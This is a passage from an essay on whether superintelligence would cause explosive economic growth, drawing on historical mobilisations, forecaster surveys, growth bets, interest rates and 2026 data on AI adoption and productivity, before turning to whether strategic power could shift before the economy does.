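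How much this would help depends on what caused the earlier delays. Engineers and managers spent years learning how to lay out an electric factory, and a superintelligence might reduce that to days. Owners also kept old plants because they still worked. Suppose an old plant makes goods for $80 each, while a new one would cost $90 per item, made up of $60 to run and $30 to build. The owner keeps the old plant. If the running cost fell to $20, the total would be $50 and it would pay to rebuild at once. A technology that cuts costs much more than electricity did should therefore spread faster, even among owners who are reluctant to change.

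New firms could also take business from old ones. A bank that takes ten years to agree on a reorganisation may lose its customers to a competitor that had AI staff from the start. This works well where anyone may enter the market, but badly for air traffic control, which has no competitor, and for hospitals that need a licence.

The remaining delay comes from construction, legal authority and consent. A superintelligence could draft a new medical licensing law in seconds, but a parliament would still have to pass it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreements over AI's long-run effects are mostly philosophical disagreements about technological change, not about the technology itself. This is partly right, but what caused past delays is an empirical question. Much of the delay in adopting electricity had little to do with a failure to think of the right design,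 so for superintelligence a lag of several years seems easier to defend than forty years or none.

### American war production

The United States in the Second World War is the standard example of an economy reorganising quickly. The country made about 2,000 military aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944, so yearly production doubled roughly every 11 months. Shipyards delivered about 1 million deadweight tons of merchant ships in 1941 and 19 million in 1943. The first Liberty ship, a cargo vessel built to a standard design, took about eight months to build. By the middle of the war, the average was around six weeks.

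The economy as a whole grew much more slowly than its aircraft factories. Official figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis put real GDP growth at:

| Year | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|
| 1940 | 8.8 percent |
| 1941 | 17.7 percent |
| 1942 | 18.9 percent |
| 1943 | 17.0 percent |
| 1944 | 8.0 percent |
| 1945 | −1.0 percent |
| 1946 | −11.6 percent |

Output nearly doubled in five years. But growth in even the best year was well below the 30 percent that defines explosive growth, and it stayed above 15 percent for only three years. Aircraft production could double every year because it began as a tiny part of the economy and could take metal, machine tools and workers from other industries. Humanoid robot makers can draw on the rest of the economy in the same way today.

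Much of the military output replaced civilian output. Defence spending rose from under 2 percent of GDP in 1940 to more than a third in 1944. The government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, and private investment fell by more than half between 1941 and 1943. An economy can make this switch only once, and doing so leaves less to invest in future growth.

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in 1992 that the GDP figures greatly exaggerate wartime prosperity. Price controls hid inflation, which showed up as shortages, worse goods and black markets, so statisticians who relied on official prices overestimated real output. They also valued weapons at whatever the government paid, although consumers didn't want them. Higgs thinks genuine prosperity returned in 1946, when official GDP fell by 11.6 percent.

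His criticism matters a lot for anyone who uses the war to predict rising living standards, but much less for assessing power. The 96,000 aircraft helped to win the war, whatever their dollar value. For a contest between states, counts of aircraft and ships are better evidence than GDP.

### The bomb, the vaccines and East Asia

The three-year Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1 percent of one year's American output. It produced only a handful of bombs, but the first was ready less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission. The project did two things that an ordinary company could hardly have done. Nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work, so it paid for several at once. When copper ran short, it borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury to wind its magnets.

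Chinese scientists published the Covid-19 virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine that December. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years to develop. By the end of 2021, health workers had given about 9 billion doses of the various Covid-19 vaccines. Governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies built production lines during the trials, and regulators reviewed results as they came in. Researchers could also build on years of work on messenger RNA and related coronaviruses. Moderna dosed its first volunteer about two months after the genome was published, so most of the remaining time went on testing and production. A superintelligence that designed the vaccine in an afternoon would have saved some weeks, but the trials would still have had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease,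 unless governments accepted a different kind of evidence.

East Asia sustained fast growth for longer than the other cases. According to Comin and Hobijn, output per person in Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore grew about 6 percent a year from 1960 to 1995, a nearly eightfold increase. These economies had adopted older technologies very late, often later than sub-Saharan Africa, but adopted those invented after 1950 about as quickly as rich countries did. Japan followed a similar path earlier. Its average income rose from 42 percent of the average for today's developed countries in 1870 to 26 percent above it in 1980.

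Faster adoption probably contributed to this growth, but Comin and Hobijn's method can't prove it because it assumes that growth drives adoption, not the reverse. Economists also disagree about how much of the growth came from better technology and how much from more machines, schooling and work. Either way, these countries could buy existing machines and copy proven methods, whereas a country at the technological frontier has no more advanced country to copy.

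### Conditions for fast change

The fast cases share several conditions, though none of them had every one.

| Condition | US war production | Manhattan Project | Covid-19 vaccines | East Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer with guaranteed demand | Yes | Yes | Nearly: governments ordered in advance | No: export markets |
| Suspended rules | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly no |
| Existing plants to convert | Yes | Few | Some | Few |
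| Idle or underused labour | Yes | No | Not needed | Yes |
| Accepted emergency | Yes, after Pearl Harbor | Yes, among the few who knew | Yes | Partly: military threats |
| Known design to copy | Mostly | No | Partly | Yes |

A government that feared losing a contest over superintelligence could provide the guaranteed demand by placing orders. This would matter a great deal, because the growth in the models requires far more investment than private investors have been willing to make. In the 1940s the US government paid for most of the new war plants, so manufacturers did not have to worry about owning bomber factories that would be useless after the war.

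It could suspend rules almost as easily, and the scenario *AI 2027* describes special economic zones for this purpose. But haste can cause failures. Some Liberty ships cracked, and a few broke in two, because builders quickly welded the hulls from steel that turned brittle in cold water. A mistake in an AI system more capable than its operators could be much harder to contain.

Carmakers could convert existing factories to build robots, but they would still need gears and chips from suppliers with little spare capacity. Conversion took time even in the Second World War. Ford began building its bomber plant at Willow Run in 1941 and reached one aircraft an hour only in 1944, even though another company had already developed the design. Data centres are much easier to convert. The chips that now process customers' questions could be used for weapons design or cyber attacks without moving any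 hardware. A government could therefore redirect cognitive work in days, while a similar shift in manufacturing would take years.

Labour was easy to find in 1940, when American unemployment was still above 14 percent. By 1944 unemployment was close to 1 percent, and growth was slowing. Today's rich countries have no such reserve of unemployed workers, but a superintelligence might create one by taking over office work. The displaced office workers would need retraining, as did many of the women and farm workers who entered war plants. Eventually, robots would replace human labour, so a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth. This is the best reason to think that a mobilisation with superintelligence could grow faster, and for longer, than America did in 1942.

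It is harder to predict whether people would accept that there was an emergency. American carmakers built more than 3.5 million cars in 1941, when Europe was already at war, and stopped only after Pearl Harbor. A lead in AI might not produce a comparable event. If the leading state kept its system secret, its citizens would see no reason to put up with rationing or a power station nearby, and its rivals might not know that they had to hurry. An attack or a very public demonstration could quickly change that.

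The first country to build a superintelligence would have no existing designs to copy for the system's inventions. It could ask the system for designs, but would still have to test them. Its rivals would at least know that such a system was possible, and might steal the system itself. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, using a design copied from American plans that spies had supplied.

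## Surveys, forecasts and wagers on growth

The slow spread of electricity and computers weighs heavily on economists when they forecast what AI will do to growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The median economist expected the American economy to grow 2.5 percent a year, both in the five years to 2030 and in the five years to 2050. This is slightly optimistic by official standards. The Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both expect less than 2 percent over the next decade, according to the newsletter essay *AI's phony war?*

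The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours each. They read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, said how likely each was, and forecast growth for each.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that quickly improve solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
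| Freelance programming | Half of one-day jobs | Almost all five-day jobs | Better than every freelancer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 39 percent | 47 percent | 14 percent |
| Economists' median growth forecast, 2025–2029 | 2.0 percent | 2.6 percent | 3.3 percent |

AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a human is today. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks, which falls short of superintelligence because that would mean surpassing them at practically all cognitive tasks. But the scenario includes the capable robots that the most dramatic growth models need, so economists' forecasts for it are a fairly direct test of whether they believe those models.

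Mostly they don't. The survey's "AI experts" are the company employees and policy researchers together.

| Group | Median growth forecast, 2045–2049 | Same, if AI progress is rapid | Typical 10th to 90th percentile, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent | 1.0 to 7.0 percent |
| AI experts | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent | 2.3 to 9.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent | 1.0 to 7.0 percent |
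| General public | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent | 2.5 to 7.1 percent |

The forecasts for 2045 to 2049 are much more informative about the effects of such AI than those for 2025 to 2029, because the earlier period ends a year before the AI has to exist. By 2045, the world would have had AI and robots better than people at most tasks for at least 15 years, yet the median economist still expects only one extra percentage point of growth. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent when AI takes over most cognitive work, even without robots.

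The economists' written reasons include slow adoption, ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect a slow start, but a weaker reason to expect 3.5 percent growth after 15 years. Some respondents may also have been thinking of less capable AI than the scenario describes. According to Karger and colleagues, respondents who departed from the scenario usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, which would leave physical work as a bottleneck. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, and respondents may have stayed too close to them.

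The sample is also small. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only two economists in the final sample came from their list of especially prominent ones. Medians also don't show the extremes. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who took part as a superforecaster, reports in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that he gave rapid progress a 49 percent chance and forecast growth of 32 percent a year. When the researchers combined everyone's forecasts into a single distribution, they counted any growth above 10 percent as 10 percent.

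### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about the economy?

Published forecasts vary far more than the survey's medians. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 of them, with estimates of AI's contribution ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. But some are for productivity and others for output, and they cover different areas (the United States, Europe or the world).

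The lowest forecast comes from the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percent in total over ten years. He started from estimates that 20 percent of American work tasks are exposed to AI and that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those within the decade, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He then assumed that AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27 percent on average, and adjusted for labour's share of total costs. In 2023, Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, assuming that it could replace up to a quarter of current work. That forecast covers the ten years after AI is widely adopted, whenever that happens.

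At the other end, Korinek and Suh (2024) assumed that AI would be able to do all work within 20 years and got growth of about 18 percent a year, with wages falling by around 85 percent. The 30 points come from Epoch AI's GATE model. People who quote the full range often miss that Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, said he did not personally predict growth like that for the United States over the next ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035, but a large part of that gap depends on GATE.

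Acemoglu assumes that firms automate a twentieth of tasks, while Korinek assumes that AI does everything, so each could accept the other's arithmetic. Cunningham concluded that forecasters mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve, not about economics. Karger and colleagues tested this claim and concluded that forecasters mainly disagree about economics.

About 84 percent of the variance in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement between economists made up the other 16 percent, nearly all of it about how fast the economy would grow within a given scenario. Disagreement about how likely the scenarios were contributed 0.3 percent.

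Economists still disagree about how fast AI will progress. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a less than 17 percent chance, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. Their disagreement hardly affects the growth forecasts because they think AI progress hardly affects growth. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 7 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent. Their overall forecasts differ by about 0.1 percentage points if both think rapid progress would raise growth from 2.3 to 3.3 percent, but would differ by more than 3.5 points if both thought it would raise growth to 30 percent.

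Both findings can be right, because they describe different people. Economists disagree mostly about what capable AI would do to output. The published forecasts at the two ends of Cunningham's list differ more about how capable the AI will be. The survey's groups differ surprisingly little on either question, apart from the AI experts' higher forecasts for 2050.

Another expert panel, which answered in February 2026, thought rapid AI progress more likely than Karger's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were much the same. Forecasters have a mixed record on AI progress itself. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three well-known tests. A later group, covered in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, did better.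 Its median forecast was right or fairly close on four tests and 20 points too low on a fifth, which measures hacking skill. Nobody has a comparable record on growth after superintelligence, and most of the questions discussed here don't ask about it.

### Forecasts from people in the AI industry

On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told finance officials at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. He made this conditional on AI spreading through the economy in the coming year, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. The figure comes from the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, and the researchers do not estimate how likely that scenario is. Their modest scenario gives $34.1 trillion and their substantial one $36.3 trillion. All three figures are in 2025 prices.

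Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, describes a US GDP of $44 trillion in 2030 as an increase of almost 50 percent. That is the increase from today; the gain over a 2030 economy without AI is 32 percent. Growth would still have to average roughly 10 percent a year to reach $44 trillion by 2030. At the 2.5 percent that the median economist expects, the United States would reach it around 2040.

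Clark admitted the number sounds outlandish. He said it assumed the technology would keep improving, and that growth on this scale would require new industries and inventions. That requirement fits the model poorly, because new ideas add almost nothing to its output by 2030.

Dario Amodei's figure of 10 to 15 percent growth a year is in the same range. In 2025 he also suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. The economists in Karger's survey expect unemployment of 6 percent in 2030 even if AI progress is rapid.

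Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an AI investment fund, went much further in 2024. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes his suggestion that growth could reach 30 percent a year and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year", by the end of this decade. He was forecasting growth after an intelligence explosion, so his forecast bears more directly than most on how superintelligence would affect growth. But it is very loose, since two doublings a year would be growth of 300 percent, ten times his lower figure.

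All three men have a financial interest in people believing that AI will be enormously valuable. They may also know things about unreleased systems that economists don't. Clark used his speech to ask for strict international rules, which would not obviously help sell software. But knowing what a model can do gives him no special insight into how fast hospitals will adopt it or who will pay for the data centres. The AI experts in Karger's survey, about half of whom work at AI companies, expect far less than these three do.

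A modest growth forecast doesn't always mean that the forecaster expects little from AI. The same paper quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, as expecting growth to stay at 5 percent a year until that happens. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the labour economist Gad Levanon expects growth of 3 to 4 percent through 2031 if there is no recession, because he foresees a second investment boom in products that use AI.

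### A wager on 15 percent growth

In August 2026 several people put money on the question. The fast-growth side includes the philosopher William MacAskill, co-author of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The other side includes Benjamin Moll, one of the two economists who called double-digit growth extremely unlikely. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms:

- The fast-growth side wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its previous peak. The peak is the highest quarterly figure recorded up to a year before that quarter.
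- Official figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis decide the matter, and only humans count as people.
- The fast-growth side staked $60,000 and the other side $240,000, adjusted for inflation.

Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession alone would not count. The threshold is very high for peacetime, though on annual figures the war years 1941 and 1942 would both have met it. The fast-growth side would lose even if the economy grew 10 percent a year for seven years and nearly doubled.

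Odds of four to one imply a probability of 20 percent. That figure is a boundary between the two sides' beliefs rather than an average of them, because only someone who thinks the chance is higher should expect to profit from backing fast growth. It may also understate what the fast-growth side believes. If the economy explodes, those who bet on fast growth would collect when they are probably already much richer and need the money less, so they should demand generous odds. This applies less to MacAskill, whose $40,000 would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. Another reason to demand generous odds is that winners would have trouble collecting after a catastrophe.

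The bet has apparently grown since. In November, EconoTimes described a version at the same odds in which Moll stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel backing fast growth and the economist Robin Hanson opposing it. In an older and much longer bet, described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if AI transforms the world economy by the end of 2044, for better or worse. We can't infer what informed people in general believe from a handful of bettors, but betting at least requires them to say what would prove them wrong.

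### What interest rates imply

Financial markets collect the views of far more people. A standard rule in economics links the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, to expected growth:

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth of consumption per person

θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save, and companies that expect a boom want to borrow, so both push interest rates up. With impatience at 1 percent and θ at 1, growth of 2 percent implies a real interest rate of about 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies about 31 percent.

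In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this argument to conclude that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades. They pointed out that an expected catastrophe would raise rates too, because people who expect to die soon have less reason to save. We therefore couldn't tell from high rates whether investors agreed with Aschenbrenner or with Yudkowsky, but low rates would count against both.

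In 2025 the real yield on 30-year American government bonds was about 2.5 percent. The same rule would put that yield at around 20 percent if investors were certain that 30 percent growth would begin in ten years and last, so they clearly aren't certain of it.

If investors thought an explosion was merely possible, bond yields would look much more ordinary. Suppose investors see a 20 percent chance, the same as in the wager, that within 30 years they will be so rich that a bond's payout is practically worthless to them. They would then pay about 20 percent less for the bond, which, spread over 30 years, raises its yield by only about 0.7 percentage points. The real yield on these bonds rose by around 3 points between late 2021 and late 2023, largely because central banks were fighting inflation, so a 0.7-point rise caused by AI would be very hard to detect.

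Prediction markets on growth itself don't yet help much. Robinhood's *US real GDP growth in 2029* is based on the official growth figure for that year. Its terms give "6.1% or above" as an example of a single outcome, so a trader who expected 7 percent growth would buy the same contract as one who expected 30 percent.

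## What economic data show so far

AI companies already earn a lot of money. Citing unnamed sources, Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. The two companies' combined revenue equals less than half a percent of American GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad.

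Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to the Financial Times. Much of that goes on data centres, which affect GDP well before they make anyone more productive.

### How data centres raise GDP before anyone uses them

Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on one, with $4 billion going to American builders and suppliers and $6 billion to imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the $6 billion of imports because other countries produced them, so American GDP is $4 billion higher that year.

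The spending adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If the company spends $10 billion again the next year, that adds nothing to growth, and if the company then stops spending, GDP falls by $4 billion, other things being equal.

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The annual rate assumes a full year at the quarter's pace; growth within the quarter was about 1.1 percent. Investment in computers and similar equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent, according to the first estimate, reported in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

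The best estimate of AI's contribution to economic growth after imports is close to zero. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers, parts and semiconductors subtracted. His figures include computers and software unrelated to AI and leave out the construction of data centres and power stations. Much of that construction money stays in the country, so the true contribution was probably somewhat above zero.

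Buying an imported server leaves GDP unchanged, because the server adds as much to investment as it subtracts through imports. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) is therefore mistaken in claiming that AI investment is holding back American growth. It bases the claim on analysts' calculation that imported AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth.

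Quarterly figures are also too unreliable to reveal a small effect. The first estimate of third-quarter growth was 3.4 percent, and revised software prices accounted for much of the later increase to 4.3 percent, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). The revision was nearly as large as the extra growth that the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expects from rapid AI progress.

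### Productivity has not clearly accelerated

If AI were making workers much more productive, output per hour should be rising faster. It rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019.

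Faster growth since 2019 has left productivity about 5 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate. But nearly three years of that growth came before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and growth over the past year was no faster than the average since 2019. Output per hour also rises when workers have more equipment, so even a clear acceleration wouldn't prove that AI was the cause.

Labour's share of output fell to 53 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share also falls in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, but the actual share has been falling since about 2000, so AI can't be the main reason for the decline.

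### More firms use AI, but most use it lightly

The Census Bureau asks a large sample of American firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. About 18 percent said yes in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026. The latest figure, for late October, is 24.2 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Large firms are more likely to use AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison calculates a recent average of 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees.

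Comparisons with earlier years are difficult because the bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function. Willison's chart shows AI use among large firms rising from about 12 percent in September 2025 to about 30 percent in February 2026, but much of the increase probably comes from the new wording. Then in October 2026, after an order from President Trump, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so a firm that reports using "Super Intelligence" may only have a chatbot. The share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, though nobody has shown that the new name was the reason.

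Other surveys find much higher adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of firms actively use AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September. Surveys reach different firms and define use differently, so a rise within one survey is more informative than a comparison between two.

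AI use is still shallow almost everywhere. Executives in the four-country survey use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 57 percent of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Goldman Sachs surveyed former participants in its small-business programme, who are not typical of American firms, and found that 86 percent used AI. Only 18 percent of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

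AI's effect on firms' results is smaller still. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. The executives expect it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three, or less than half a percent a year. The consulting firm McKinsey found in August 2026 that 37 percent of firms saw some effect from AI on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. In a government survey, half of British adopters reported higher productivity, but the gains were generally modest, according to ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026).

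Businesses appear to be giving AI harder work. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to the company's most capable reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November 2026, while all requests rose 1.4-fold. These are OpenAI's own data about its customers, and request counts measure how much people use AI, not how much they benefit from it.

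### Where the gains go in software

AI has spread furthest in programming, where researchers can follow the work from a line of code to a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) did this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a less reliable comparison because many of them might have been using AI privately.

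The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. For developers who had adopted all three, activity rose as follows:

| Stage of the work | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for colleagues to review) | 2.5 times |
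| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

A 180 percent rise in commits led to a 30 percent rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps had appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Either the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

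They attribute the pattern to weak links, since people still review the code and decide what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. At 0.25, if writing code were half the cost of making software, free code would raise output by only 26 percent with everything else fixed.

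Some of the shrinkage may not be a real loss. AI tends to write longer code than necessary, so 17 times as many lines is less than 17 times as much work. A team can also put more improvements into each release instead of releasing more often. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where some of the gains may appear.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one software company's internal records, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year.

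The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, 2.09 times as many. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which removes whatever changed for everyone in the same month, is that AI raised pull requests by 46 percent. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The company paid for unlimited AI tools and was keen on them, so a typical firm would probably gain less.

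The extra code doubled the load on each reviewer, and the company responded by automating much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Engineers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring, but nobody measured whether the extra code benefited customers.

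The two studies suggest different futures. In the GitHub data, the stages done by people limit the gains, but managers at the company partly removed such a stage in less than a year once it became a nuisance. However, AI helped much less with old code, raising pull requests by 44 percent in projects started since 2022 but by a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones. Factory owners had a similar problem when they installed electric motors in old buildings.

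### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) offers one explanation of how weak productivity figures could precede large gains. A firm that adopts a powerful technology has to redesign its procedures, retrain its staff and clean up its data. This work is an investment, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output. Measured productivity therefore stalls or dips at first, then rises strongly when the investment pays off, in a curve shaped roughly like a J.

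Suppose a firm of 100 people moves five of them from serving customers to redesigning the work. Its measured output per person falls 5 percent. Three years later the redesign is finished, and the same 100 people produce 10 percent more than they did originally. Measured productivity has risen 16 percent from its low point, although the true improvement is 10 percent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this to computers. They calculated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures, once they counted the hidden investment that went with hardware and software.

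The J-curve could well describe AI too, but there is little evidence so far. In the company He and colleagues studied, the gain grew from about 1.5 times after three months of use to 2 times after nine. That looks like the result of learning, although the AI models also improved over those months. But executives who use AI for 1.5 hours a week don't seem to be reorganising their firms much. The theory is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can read flat productivity as the bottom of the J and rising productivity as the upswing. A better test would be whether firms that reorganised early become more productive than similar firms that did not.

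### Electricity, grid connections and memory chips

Data centre capacity limits how much AI customers can use, even when demand is strong. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. Meeting that demand requires new power stations, and the laboratory found that a typical power project completed in 2023 had applied for its grid connection nearly five years earlier. In December 2025, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, held an auction for generating capacity for 2027–28 and fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target. Local opposition to data centres adds to the delay.

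Memory chips are also scarce, and new factories for them take years to build. According to the manufacturer Micron, the fast memory that AI processors need uses about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would leave the consumer memory business to supply its larger customers, many of them building data centres.

A superintelligence would face these limits from its first day, because it would have to run in existing data centres. Better algorithms could let it do more with the same chips and electricity, perhaps very quickly. The shortages limit how many copies can work at once, not how capable each one is, so they matter much more for running every office in the country than for a few projects that a government considers urgent.

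### What changes when AI needs less help

AI can be very capable for years without having much effect on the economy. Today's lag exists partly because people still have to check the AI's work and decide what to do with it, so a superintelligence would not necessarily take years as well. The human part of code review, for example, shrank quickly once AI could do a passable job of it, and a superintelligence would presumably review code better than any engineer.

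Another part of the gap would remain because people have limited time to try new apps, however good the apps are. The app marketplace results are therefore stronger evidence against explosive growth than the code review results.

We also can't tell from the 2026 figures which of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios we are in, because all three would involve modest productivity growth now. Firms that hand whole processes to AI, including the checking, would provide more informative evidence. If their sales and profits rose about as fast as the amount of work their AI did, the gap would be closing.

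## The argument that power can shift before the economy grows

An AI that took decades to transform the economy might still shift the balance of power within a few years. The argument for this is short:

1. Strategic effect and economic growth need different capabilities.
2. Some strategic uses need fewer users, less hardware and less consent than growth does.
3. Strategic effect can therefore come first.

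The conclusion is only that it can, so someone could accept the argument and still bet on the economy moving first.

The first premise matters most for AI that falls short of superintelligence. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based on interviews with national security leaders, describes "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas such as cyber-security. Such a system might break into military networks long before any AI could run a warehouse. A superintelligence would have practically all cognitive skills at once, so the argument would rest mostly on the second premise.

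### Two paths from capability to effect

| Step | Raising national output | Cyber operations and advice | New weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Most tasks, including physical ones | A few cognitive skills | Research and engineering |
| Access | Millions of firms, at a price below the wages saved | One agency, at almost any price | One government and its contractors |
| Integration | Firms, customers and regulators all adjust | One organisation adjusts | Armed forces test, train and reorganise |
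| Construction | Data centres, robots and factories | Little beyond existing data centres | Production lines, missiles, satellites |
| Effect | When a large share of output has changed | At the first successful use | When enough weapons are in service |

To raise national output, a newly trained superintelligence would have to go through every one of these steps, which took electricity decades.

A government that wanted to break into a rival's networks could start with a single agency. The agency would have to give the AI system its intelligence files, decide which of the system's plans to trust and get permission to act. It would not need customers, new factories or the rival's consent, so mass access and construction would not slow it down. Only one organisation would have to integrate the system, although even that may be slow. The agency would also need computing power quickly. Pruet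 and colleagues suggest measuring how long a country would take to redirect its computing to a national purpose.

New weapons don't require widespread access to AI, but they still have to be built. This matters a great deal when considering whether a lead in AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, which is the hardest test of the argument.

### Christiano's definition and Kokotajlo's reply

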